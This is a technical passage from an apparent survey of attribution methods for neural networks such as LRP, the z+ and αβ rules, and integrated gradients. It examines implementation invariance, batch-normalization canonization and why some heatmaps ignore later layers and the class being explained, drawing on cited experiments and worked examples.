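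The result changes if LRP-0 counts the biases. In f, x1 receives 3, x2 receives −1 and the output neuron's bias receives −1. In g, the first hidden neuron has a relevance of 2 and a weighted sum of 3 − 1 = 2, so it passes 3 to x1 and −1 to its own bias, and x2 again receives −1. Both networks now have the attribution (3, −1).

| Method | Attribution for f | Attribution for g |
| --- | --- | --- |
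| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias spread evenly | 2.5, −1.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias counted | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1, bias counted | 2, −0.5 | 4, −1 |
| z+ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The published counterexample therefore applies to only one treatment of the bias, not to LRP-0 in general. On ReLU networks, LRP-0 with biases counted equals gradient×input, which depends only on the function and the input. The total bias share is also the same for equivalent networks, because it equals the output minus the sum of the input scores. Only its location differs, since the bias is in the output neuron of f and in a hidden neuron of g.

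Leaving out the biases redistributes this share of −1 over the inputs in each network. In f, the bias belongs to a neuron that receives both x1 and x2, so their scores change by −1.5 and 0.5, respectively. In g, it belongs to a neuron that receives only x1, so only the score of x1 changes, by −1.

When a network has biases, LRP-0 thus cannot both be implementation invariant and give input scores that sum to the output. Counting the biases makes it invariant, but the input scores in this example then sum to 2 while the output is 1. If the biases are left out, the scores sum to 1 but depend on how the network implements the function. In a network without biases, the two versions are the same and LRP-0 has both properties.

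Path methods, which integrate gradients along a route from a reference point to the input, can combine implementation invariance with completeness even in networks with biases. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, according to which only path methods satisfy these two conditions as well as linearity (a weighted sum of two networks receives the weighted sum of their attributions) and the requirement that an input on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero. They note that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, also qualify. Meeting all four conditions therefore requires gradients at more points than the input itself.

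The invariance of LRP-0 also depends on the activation function. The sigmoid function σ satisfies σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x), so a single sigmoid neuron has an equivalent network with a negated weight and an output bias of 1. At x = 1, both networks output about 0.73. If biases are counted as contributions, LRP-0 assigns the full 0.73 to x in the first network. In the second, the hidden neuron contributes −0.27 and the bias contributes 1, so x receives −0.27. The same input therefore counts as evidence for the output in one network and against it in the other. Gradient×input gives about 0.20 in both.

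Even gradients can violate implementation invariance in practice. The expression 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) equals x everywhere, so its derivative is 1. But at x = 1 both ReLUs receive an input of zero, where software usually sets their derivative to zero, so the computed gradient is 0. Inputs rarely land exactly on such a point, so this matters less than the failures of the other rules.

### Paths that cancel

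The z+ rule passes the test with f and g because it ignores negative biases. It fails when a network contains positive and negative paths that cancel. Consider a network for ReLU(x1 + x2) that also has a third input:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  h2 = ReLU(8·x3),  h3 = ReLU(8·x3)

y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3)

The neurons h2 and h3 are always equal and cancel in the output, so x3 never affects it. At (1, 1, 1), the hidden activations are 2, 8 and 8, and the output is 2. The z+ rule drops the negative contribution of h3 and divides the output between h1 and h2 in the ratio 2 to 8. The neuron h1 receives 0.4, which x1 and x2 share equally, and h2 passes 1.6 to x3. So x3 gets 80% of the relevance despite having no effect on the output.

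Replacing 8 with 198 would raise x3's score to 1.98. In general, paths of strength k give x3 a score of 2k/(k + 2), so whoever builds the network can move almost all the relevance to an input of their choice without changing any prediction.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| γ, γ = 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| γ, γ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
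| z+ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

In the αβ row, neurons without negative contributions pass all their relevance through the positive pool. LRP-0 assigns 8 to h2 and −8 to h3, and these cancel at x3. Every other rule in the table treats positive and negative contributions differently, so the relevance on the two paths does not cancel. All five rules conserve relevance here, so checking the total would not reveal these differences.

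In the plain network ReLU(x1 + x2), with no connection to x3, every rule in the table gives the attribution (1, 1, 0). Any function that ignores an input can be implemented by a network with no connection to that input. So an implementation-invariant rule that gives zero to unconnected inputs must give zero to every input the function ignores. The score of 1.6 shows that the z+ rule breaks both implementation invariance and the theorem's fourth condition.

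We can also understand the error through Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD). At the output neuron, the z+ rule lowers h1 and h2 in proportion until the sum is zero, which happens at h1 = 1.6, h2 = 6.4 and h3 = 8. No input can produce this root point, because h2 and h3 are always equal. DTD checks that each activation is non-negative, but not whether the activations can occur together.

### Cancelling paths in VGG19

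*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) builds the same kind of failure into the image classifier VGG19. The test places four pictures in a two-by-two grid and passes each one separately through the convolutional layers. The classification layers for a given picture have zero weights to the other three, so they receive only that picture's features. Any relevance on the other three is therefore certainly wrong, whereas most heatmaps can't be judged with that certainty.

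On the unmodified network, LRP and the gradient methods passed this test almost perfectly. Rao and colleagues then inserted a linear layer between the last convolutional features and the classification layers. Most of its neurons copy the features of the picture being classified. Of the two extra neurons, one computes the sum of all the features of the other three pictures, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Both feed the next layer with equal weights, so their contributions cancel and every output stays the same.

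With the z+ rule, most of the relevance now goes to the extra neuron with the positive sum, and from there to the three irrelevant pictures. Rao and colleagues show this in example heatmaps, where nearly all the relevance has moved, but they do not give a percentage.

The outcome depends on the rule used for the altered layers. In their main experiments, Rao and colleagues used LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule only in the convolutional ones. LRP-ε would have assigned the two extra neurons relevance of equal size and opposite sign, which would have cancelled one layer below. The same trick would still work between two convolutional layers, where the z+ rule applies.

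Nobody would train a network with such a layer by accident, and the demonstration does not show how often ordinary networks contain large contributions that nearly cancel. But it does show that high z+ relevance on part of an image is not enough to conclude that the part influenced the output. In the same paper, the z+ configuration was still among the best at another task, locating the right picture in a grid of four that could all influence the output.

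### Three networks for a maximum

Equivalent networks can also receive different explanations when none of their neurons is superfluous. In a 2019 book chapter, Grégoire Montavon compared gradient-based and propagation-based explanations, testing conservation, continuity and implementation invariance both for the final explanation and at intermediate layers. According to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022), Montavon tested invariance by computing explanations for two implementations of the same function, and found that their scores were very different.

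The function max(x1, x2), which served as the example for continuity, shows how large such differences can be. For non-negative inputs, each of these networks computes it:

A = 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.5·ReLU(x2 − x1) + 0.5·ReLU(x1 + x2)

B = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2)

C = ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1)

At (2, 1), the output is 2. In network B, both hidden neurons have an activation of 1. The z+ rule assigns the first neuron's relevance to x1, because x2 has a negative weight there, and the second neuron's relevance to x2. In network C, the first neuron is inactive and the second passes all the relevance to x1. Network A distributes relevance in two portions of 0.5 and 1.5 units, and splits the larger one between x1 and x2 in the ratio 2 to 1.

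| Network | z+ attribution | LRP-0 attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| C | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Depending on the network, the smaller input gets a quarter of the relevance, half of it or none. With a dedicated max-pooling layer, it would get one third, because DTD's proportional rule for such layers assigns 4/3 to the larger input and 2/3 to the smaller.

On network A, the z+ rule gives the two inputs nearly equal scores at (1.01, 1), which seems reasonable. On network B, it gives them 0.01 and 1 at the same point, so almost all the relevance goes to the smaller input. Network B's scores still change continuously as x2 overtakes x1, so a continuous explanation can still depend on how the network implements the function.

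### Rewritings that do no harm

Implementation invariance requires explanations to be the same for all equivalent networks, but some ways of rewriting a network are far more common than others. Two of these common rewrites don't change the explanations that most LRP rules produce.

A hidden ReLU neuron can be rescaled. If someone multiplies all its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number t, its activation grows by the factor t, and dividing its outgoing weights by t cancels the change. Its contribution to each neuron above stays the same:

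(t·a_j) · (w_jk / t) = a_j w_jk

The contributions to the neuron from the layer below all scale by the factor t, so their proportions do not change. Rules that divide relevance in proportion to contributions, including LRP-0, z+, αβ and γ, therefore give the same attribution.

A hidden neuron can also be replaced by two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. Each copy contributes half as much, receives half the relevance and divides it in the same proportions, so the inputs end up with the same totals. An unequal split such as 30% and 70% also preserves the totals. But under the z+, αβ and γ rules, the totals can change if one fraction is negative. For example, writing a contribution h as 9·h − 8·h creates a pair of opposing paths like the one that gave a misleading result under the z+ rule.

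The w² rule fails both tests in the upper layers because it uses weights but not activations. For example, for y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) at (1, 1), the rule assigns each input a relevance of 1.

- Rescaling the first hidden neuron by t = 10 reduces its outgoing weight to 0.1. The squared weights are 0.01 and 1, so x1 receives 0.02 and x2 receives 1.98.
- Duplicating the first hidden neuron produces outgoing weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The squares are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so x1 receives 2/3 and x2 receives 4/3.

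In the first layer, where people normally use the rule, rescaling a hidden neuron doesn't affect the result. It multiplies all the neuron's squared incoming weights by the same factor, and that factor cancels. The zB rule is unaffected there for the same reason.

LRP-ε is only approximately invariant to rescaling. Rescaling changes the size of a neuron's weighted sum but not the stabilizer ε, which therefore absorbs a different fraction of the relevance.

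These cases somewhat weaken the practical argument for the axiom. If two training runs reach the same function with weights that differ only by rescaling, duplication or neuron order, the z+ rule gives both networks the same explanation. The argument applies to the z+ rule only if the two networks arrange their positive and negative contributions differently.

### Batch normalization

Many image classifiers contain a component that can be rewritten in a way that does matter. Batch normalization stabilizes training by standardizing the values inside a network. Once training is over, its statistics are fixed, and it multiplies each value by a constant and adds another:

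BN(z) = s·(z − μ) + β

Here μ is the average of z recorded during training, s combines a learned scale with the recorded standard deviation, and β is a learned shift. This operation is linear, so one can merge it with a neighbouring linear or convolutional layer without changing the network's function.

The sign of the normalization's scale s can decide which input receives the relevance. Suppose a neuron has weights w = (1, −1) and receives x = (1, 3), so its weighted sum is −2. A normalization with s = −1 and no shift turns this into 2, which passes through a ReLU. If the layers stay separate, the 2 units of relevance pass through the normalization to the neuron below. The z+ rule keeps only the positive weight, so x1 receives all the relevance. Merging the layers changes the weights to (−1, 1), so the same rule gives all the relevance to x2.

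The merged version gives the more sensible answer, because raising x2 raises the output and raising x1 lowers it. LRP-0 gives −1 and 3 in both cases.

A positive scale causes no such reversal when the normalization directly follows the weighted sum, because it multiplies all the weights by the same positive number. When the normalization comes after the ReLU, merging can change the explanation even if the scale is positive. Suppose two activations of 1 and 5 have recorded averages of 3 and 1, with s = 1 and β = 0. Their normalized values are −2 and 4, and the next neuron adds them to get 2. The z+ rule assigns a relevance of 0 to the first activation and 2 to the second. After merging, the neuron adds the original 1 and 5 and has a bias of −4. The z+ rule ignores this bias and assigns the activations relevances of 1/3 and 5/3.

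LRP-0 gives 1 and 5 in both networks if it includes every bias, including the shift within the normalization. Skipping the normalization gives −2 and 4 instead. The input shift problem recurs here in higher layers because normalization moves the zero point of each activation.

Merging the layers does not change gradient×input, but normalization can still make it less useful. Rao and colleagues found that blurring gradient×input maps greatly improved their localization on VGG19, which has no batch normalization, but did not systematically improve it on a version that has it. Their explanation is that centring makes the sign of an activation, and so of its contribution, nearly random, while the biases carry the direction of the evidence.

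### Canonization

The usual remedy is canonization, which means rewriting a network into a functionally equivalent standard form before explaining it. For batch normalization, the standard form has no separate normalization layers. If the normalization follows a layer with weights w and bias b, the merged layer has

w_new = s·w,  b_new = s·(b − μ) + β

If it precedes the layer, each input has its own constants, and the merged layer has

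w_new,i = s_i·w_i,  b_new = b + Σ_i w_i·(β_i − s_i·μ_i)

Pahde and colleagues point out a problem with the second case when convolutional layers pad the border of an image with zeros, as they often do. These zeros have not been normalized, so the merged bias would have to vary by position, which standard convolutional layers do not allow.

DenseNet, an image classifier in which each block passes its output to all later blocks, requires an extra step. Its normalization comes before a ReLU, which stands between it and the next convolution. It can't be merged backward either, because the earlier layers feed several blocks with different normalizations. Pahde and colleagues swap the normalization and the ReLU, replacing the ReLU by a function that switches at the value where the normalized result is zero:

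z₀ = μ − β/s

The new function returns the original value if the normalized value is positive and z₀ otherwise. The normalization then comes directly before the convolution and can be merged with it. For negative scales, the printed definition switches at −z₀. This is probably a misprint, because the swap is exact only if the function switches at z₀.

### Measurements before and after merging

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared merging with the older practice of skipping the normalization layers in the backward pass. They used the z+ rule, with the zB rule for the pixels, and judged the heatmaps by eye.

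Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, had seven convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalization, and an accuracy of 93.8%. Merging made the objects stand out more clearly from the background. Skipping the normalization worked when the background was uniform and differed strongly in colour from the object, but gave poor heatmaps for pictures with varied backgrounds, such as those of a frog, a horse and a deer. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the difference between merging and skipping was small and appeared mainly inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9.

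Neither treatment worked for fully connected networks on the same digits. The heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image, although the networks classified at least 97% of the digits correctly. A similar network without normalization had usable heatmaps. Guillemot and colleagues suspect that the digits' fixed position in the image contributes to the problem, and they advise caution when combining fully connected networks with normalization.

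Their standard was that a heatmap should mark the pixels a person would look at. That standard can show that merging produces more attractive heatmaps, but not that the networks used those pixels.

Pahde and colleagues made the comparison numerically on four classifiers, using photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Their faithfulness score is the average fall in the class score as they blur parts of the image in order of relevance. Their localization score measures how much of the relevance lies within the box around the object. Higher is better for both. One LRP configuration, called ε+, combines LRP-ε with the z+ rule, and the other uses the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1.

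| Network | LRP configuration | Faithfulness, before and after merging | Relevance in the box, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | ε+ | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.64, 0.71 |
| VGG-16 | αβ | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.65, 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | ε+ | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | αβ | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ε+ | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.69, 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | αβ | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.73 |
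| DenseNet-121 | ε+ | 0.26, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 | αβ | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.68, 0.81 |

The two numbers in each cell would be equal for an implementation-invariant method, so the gap between them also measures how far each configuration is from invariance on ordinary networks. Merging usually helped. Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, had the largest gain in faithfulness, from 0.15 to 0.31 on DenseNet. Without merging, many DenseNet heatmaps concentrated on small groups of pixels that had little effect on the output.

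The main exception is EfficientNet with the αβ rule, where merging worsened results on both measures. Pahde and colleagues conclude that this rule suits EfficientNet poorly. On a network that answers questions about images, merging raised another localization score for complex questions from 0.54 to 0.63 with LRP, but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.62 with Excitation Backprop.

The form of the network also affects which rule works best. Pahde and colleagues searched over 2,592 configurations for VGG-13, half of them with merged layers, varying the γ parameter separately in four groups of layers. Merging strongly affected which γ in the lowest layers gave the most faithful explanations. A setting tuned on one form of a network may therefore work poorly on the other.

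Canonization makes explanations comparable between networks that differ only in how they handle normalization, but it does not make the rules implementation invariant. Networks A, B and C contain no normalization to merge, so their three z+ attributions still differ. The layer that Rao and colleagues added to VGG19 is linear, so it could be merged into the next layer, which would remove the cancelling sums. However, a ReLU after the two sums would prevent the merge. The ReLU would set the negative sum to zero, so the attacker would need two positive copies with opposite outgoing weights, as in the example with x3.

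Some methods violate implementation invariance even though merging normalization layers does not affect them. One is Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass only at the ReLUs. Pahde and colleagues left it out of their comparison because merging does not affect it, but it gave different attributions to the equivalent networks in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. Passing a test with merged normalization layers is therefore weak evidence of implementation invariance.

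## Insensitivity to later layers and to the class being explained

The properties discussed so far require an explanation to stay the same when the network's behaviour stays the same. An explanation should also change when the behaviour changes. If someone replaces the last layer of a classifier with random weights, the predictions become worthless, and a heatmap that looks the same as before cannot be explaining them. Adebayo and others (2018) tested explanation methods by randomizing a trained network's weights one layer after another, starting at the output, and checking whether the heatmaps changed. They reported that two methods failed, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that DTD and several common LRP rules fail too, and traced much of the failure to a fact about matrices.

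### Multiplying non-negative matrices

One can write a propagation rule as a matrix Z for each layer. Column k lists the fractions of neuron k's relevance that go to the neurons below, so the backward pass through n layers is a product:

R_input = Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n · R_output

Under the z+ rule, which counts only positive contributions, the matrices Z_1, Z_2, and so on have no negative entries, and each of their columns sums to 1. Each column of Z_1 is the heatmap that a single first-layer neuron would produce. Multiplying Z_1 by Z_2 replaces these columns with weighted averages of them. Every further layer averages them again, so the columns grow more alike.

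Once the columns are all the same, the product has rank one. It turns any set of relevances from later layers into the same heatmap, multiplied by some number. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes that number, except perhaps its sign.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices has rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two columns are orthogonal when their neurons pass relevance to entirely different neurons in the layer below.

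A small network shows the effect. Each hidden layer has two bias-free ReLU neurons, and the weights are the same in every layer:

M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],  M² = [[5, 4], [4, 5]],  M³ = [[14, 13], [13, 14]]

At the input (1, 1), the two neurons in each layer have equal activations, so the z+ matrix of every layer is M divided by 3. After one, two and three layers, the first column of the product is (0.667, 0.333), (0.556, 0.444) and (0.519, 0.481). The second column has the same entries in reverse order. The gap between the two entries shrinks by a factor of three per layer, to about 0.00002 after ten layers.

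There is no error yet, because a network with only positive weights really does mix its inputs in this way. The trouble starts when a later layer separates them again. Let k1 and k2 be the activations of the third hidden layer, and add two class scores:

A = 14·k1 − 13·k2 = 27·x1,  B = 14·k2 − 13·k1 = 27·x2

For positive inputs, class A depends only on x1 and class B only on x2. The z+ rule ignores the negative weights in the last layer, so it assigns all of A's relevance to k1 and all of B's to k2. The resulting attributions to (x1, x2) are (14, 13) for A and (13, 14) for B, whereas LRP-0 gives (27, 0) for A and (0, 27) for B.

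A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem does not establish how far its columns converge. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as covering a single position. When the matrices were non-negative and half their entries were zero, all columns agreed up to rounding error after seven multiplications.

### Rules and layers the theorem does not cover

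The w² and zB rules also produce no negative shares, so the theorem applies to them. It does not cover the αβ rule with β above zero, which produces negative shares, but negative shares do not guarantee that the columns stay distinct. Suppose every neuron has one positive and one negative contribution. With α = 2 and β = 1, the matrix of each layer can be [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], and multiplying three such matrices gives the columns (14, −13) and (−13, 14). After rescaling, the two heatmaps are nearly the same with the colours swapped. The example repeats one matrix, which may exaggerate the effect, so whether the columns stay distinct under the αβ rule is an empirical question.

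There is also no proof for PatternAttribution, which passed every test of input shift invariance. Its matrices multiply each weight by an entry of the direction estimated from data. Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 one direction dominates these matrices more than it dominates the plain weights, and that the dominant directions of some neighbouring layers align. They had only one set of estimated directions to examine.

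Convolutional layers slow the convergence. Neurons at opposite corners of an image share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal. The averaging therefore happens only within each neighbourhood at first, and spreads as the filters of successive layers overlap.

### What the experiments measured

Sixt and colleagues tested a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used 200 validation images and three tests:

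- They explained a random class instead of the correct one and compared the two heatmaps.
- They randomized the weights from the last layer to the first and compared the new heatmaps with the original ones. Since randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed a heatmap's sign, they also tried the inverted map and kept the better match.
- They left the network alone, put two random relevance vectors into an upper layer, and measured the angle between the results at each layer below.

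The first two tests used structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The third test covered 1,000 backward passes and used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

The methods fell into two groups. For DTD, the z+ rule, PatternAttribution, Guided Backpropagation and a few relatives, the heatmaps for the correct and the random class had an SSIM very close to 1. The remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Randomizing the weights produced the same two groups, and the first group's heatmaps stayed similar even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. For one image explained with the z+ rule on VGG-16, the rescaled heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

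In the third test, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method that modifies backpropagation except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. For the z+ rule, it exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. The αβ rule converged with the usual α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50.

LRP-0 passes because it equals gradient×input on these networks. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative contributions apart, like the αβ rule, but it passes because it lets relevance change sign between layers. For example, negative relevance that travels through a negative weight becomes positive relevance in the layer below. When Sixt and colleagues altered DeepLIFT so that relevance travelled only through weights of its own sign, it converged like the methods that fail.

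They suggest two reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Pictures in the standard datasets usually show one object, so a heatmap that marks the object looks right for whichever class the user asks about. Users can also blame the network when a heatmap looks wrong. They mention that the insensitivity may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local low-level features predict the disease and the image contains little evidence against it.

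### Mixing rules across layers

The common remedy is to use LRP-0 in the dense layers near the output and a z+ or αβ rule only in the convolutional layers below. Kohlbrenner and others evaluated such a combination in 2020 and found that its heatmaps changed with the class being explained.

The small network shows why. When LRP-0 explains class A, it gives k1 a relevance of 378 and k2 −351. The z+ rule then carries the 378 down to the inputs as (196, 182) and the −351 as (−169, −182). These sum to (27, 0), which is correct. The negative relevance cancels the part the two classes have in common. The cancellation is exact here only because the lower layers have no negative weights for the z+ rule to ignore.

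Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the dense layers of VGG-16 changes the heatmaps of the mixed rules, but only coarsely. The relevance vectors start to align as soon as the backward pass enters the convolutional layers. The dense layers therefore affect how bright each region is, but not the detail within it. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a network whose last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, where the dense layers can only rescale the heatmap on an 8 by 8 grid. The later convolutional layers still have little influence.

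ResNet-50 gains less from mixed rules. It has a single dense layer, and averaging over all positions just before that layer gives every position the same relevance vector. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7, which a few overlapping filters cover completely, so the averaging spreads across the whole image. Sixt and colleagues conclude that mixed rules do not solve the problem on this network.

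Contrastive LRP, by Gu and others, computes one heatmap for the class and one for all other classes, rescales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive part. In the small network this leaves x1 with 0.519 − 0.481, or about 0.04, and x2 with 0, which is correct for class A. But the method relies on the difference that remains after the averaging, which would be only about 0.00002 with ten hidden layers instead of three.

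### Is randomizing from the top a fair test?

Several developers of LRP disputed this use of randomization in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They first compared it with another kind of test, in which they replaced the 30 patches of a picture that each method scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three classifiers, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better on this test than the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients, but the order was reversed under randomization.

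Part of their explanation concerns SSIM, which contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two heatmaps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get a very low similarity, which is the best possible result in this test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this improves their score. The test cannot tell how much of a change comes from the new weights and how much from noise.

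They also argue that a correct explanation should keep some of its structure after top-down randomization, because the lower layers stay intact. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, randomizing the layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. A lake surface and a lawn had little relevance both before and after they randomized VGG-16 above layer 12.

Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. On ResNet-34, randomizing one convolutional layer near the output left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. The heatmap also barely changed, and nearly all of the change was in the part that had passed through the randomized layer. Since the network had changed little, an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

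Their last argument applies to any ReLU network. Large activations tend to contribute more than small ones whatever the weights are. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, one group is at least ten times as strong as the other, and the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. By their theorem, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is about 3% at most. Regions with strong activations are therefore likely to dominate the heatmap of a randomized network as well.

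Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect on an explanation, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. Their argument is persuasive, and it means that an SSIM of 0.4 should not be read as better than one of 0.6. It does less to defend the z+ rule, because two of the three tests by Sixt and colleagues leave the trained weights unchanged. Preserved activations and skip connections therefore cannot explain why a z+ heatmap stays the same when the user asks about a different class. Noise cannot explain it either, because noise makes heatmaps less similar.

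A method that is insensitive to the class could also produce the occlusion results. If a picture shows one object, blurring that object lowers the score of the correct class, so a heatmap that marks the object for every class will do well. Only a test that compares classes within one picture would show whether the heatmap depends on the class.

### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek published CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about rendered scenes of simple solids. It records which objects matter for each question, so one can check whether a heatmap marks them. The z+ rule did particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence Sixt and colleagues had described might dominate only in very deep networks.

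Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment with the same kind of network, a relation network, which they trained to an accuracy of 93.47%, close to the original's 93.3%. They computed 1,000 z+ heatmaps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same type (such as "sphere" instead of "cube"), and for the correct answer to a different question. The heatmaps for the correct and wrong answers looked the same, whereas changing the question visibly moved the relevance to other objects.

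The architecture explains how both findings can be true. A relation network attaches an encoding of the question to every pair of positions in an 8 by 8 map of image features, so a new question changes the activations in the forward pass. Positions that fit the question respond more strongly, and they receive more relevance because the z+ rule divides relevance according to activations. The choice of answer affects only the start of the backward pass, and the z+ rule discards that information there.

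In the wrong-answer test, good heatmaps for "cube" and "sphere" should overlap in position, because the evidence for or against either answer lies in the same object. They should still differ in sign or detail, since the edges that support "cube" count against "sphere". The benchmark result is evidence that z+ heatmaps can locate the object a question is about, but not that they explain the answer. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that if someone retrained the final layers for a new task, or altered them to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmaps would not reveal the change.

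### Alignment with the input

The rank-one theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps behave much like those of the z+ rule. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a single explanation for both. They observe that these methods all filter out negative terms during the backward pass, and argue that this makes the pass partially reconstruct the input.

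In a two-dimensional example, eight neurons have weight vectors of length 1 that point in evenly spaced directions, and the input points midway between two of them. The ReLU switches off the four neurons whose weight vectors point away from the input. Adding the other four weight vectors gives a vector of length 2.6 in exactly the direction of the input. Filtering out negative terms prevents cases such as the two vectors on one side of the input counting negatively, which would make the sum perpendicular to the input but just as long.

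Zheng and colleagues prove that the result approximates the input in a network with one hidden layer, many neurons and random weights that favour no direction. Another theorem suggests that alignment in an upper layer improves alignment below. On this account, randomizing the weights does no damage because random weights reconstruct the input well. On VGG-16, the heatmaps did resemble the input more with random weights than with trained ones. The trained network's heatmaps lost background such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of the bird.

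Zheng and colleagues tested their account against the rank-one theorem by deleting weights from the top layers instead of randomizing them. In the dense layer they kept 0.25% of the input neurons, and in the convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The heatmaps then lost much of their content, which they take as evidence against a theory in which no change to the top layers matters. But the theorem excludes zero columns and orthogonal columns, and deleting nearly all weights is likely to produce both. The experiment shows that the top layers can matter when most of their weights are deleted, which both theories allow.

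They also tested the argument about large activations. They started the backward pass from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, or from only the weakest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two heatmaps differed when the pass started in a lower layer but were nearly the same when it started in an upper layer. So large activations do not seem to be the reason these heatmaps stay constant. For the z+ rule, however, the rank-one theorem also predicts this similarity, since the starting vector stops mattering after enough layers. The alignment account adds most for methods the theorem does not cover, such as Guided Backpropagation.

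### Different paths, similar heatmaps

A heatmap shows only where relevance ends up. *Playing the Network Backward*, the 2026 paper that describes the αβ rule as a game, also compares the paths that relevance takes. The players' moves in this game give a probability to every path from the output down through the network. The paper compares two such distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no path in common.

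When the researchers randomized layers from the output down, the distance between paths jumped at the first randomized layer and then stayed near its value for two fully random networks. The heatmaps changed much less. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, the αβ heatmaps of the trained and the fully randomized network still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value, the highest of all the methods tested. Across individual images, the distance between paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the heatmaps.

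The small network with classes A and B behaves the same way. Under the z+ rule, every path from A passes through k1 and every path from B through k2, so the distance is 1, although the attributions are (14, 13) and (13, 14). The backward pass therefore depends on the later layers, but adding up the paths that end at the same input hides this dependence. The distance could help researchers compare the internal workings of two networks, but it does not help someone who has only the heatmap, and the paper states that the failure at the level of heatmaps stands.

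### Bounds on the scores

A more recent explanation concerns the size of the scores. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study the αβ rule with α = 1 + β and a starting relevance of 1. They prove that t layers below the output, the positive scores sum to at most

2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

and the negative scores, for β above zero, to at least −2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1). With β = 1 and three layers, the limits are 32 and −16, and the scores 14 and −13 from the αβ example lie within them. With β = 0, which is the z+ rule, all scores lie between 0 and 1.

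These limits contain no weights, whereas the corresponding limit for a gradient is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices. The result is mainly useful for estimating how many heatmaps one must average to get a stable mean, for instance when averaging over recoloured versions of a medical image. The paper also uses the result to explain LRP's low sensitivity to top-down randomization.

The bounds do not fully support that last step. They explain why random weights cannot make the scores arbitrarily large, but they allow the pattern to change completely. For example, the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy them. Tests that rescale the heatmaps before comparing them also ignore size. The rank-one argument remains the better explanation for the pattern.

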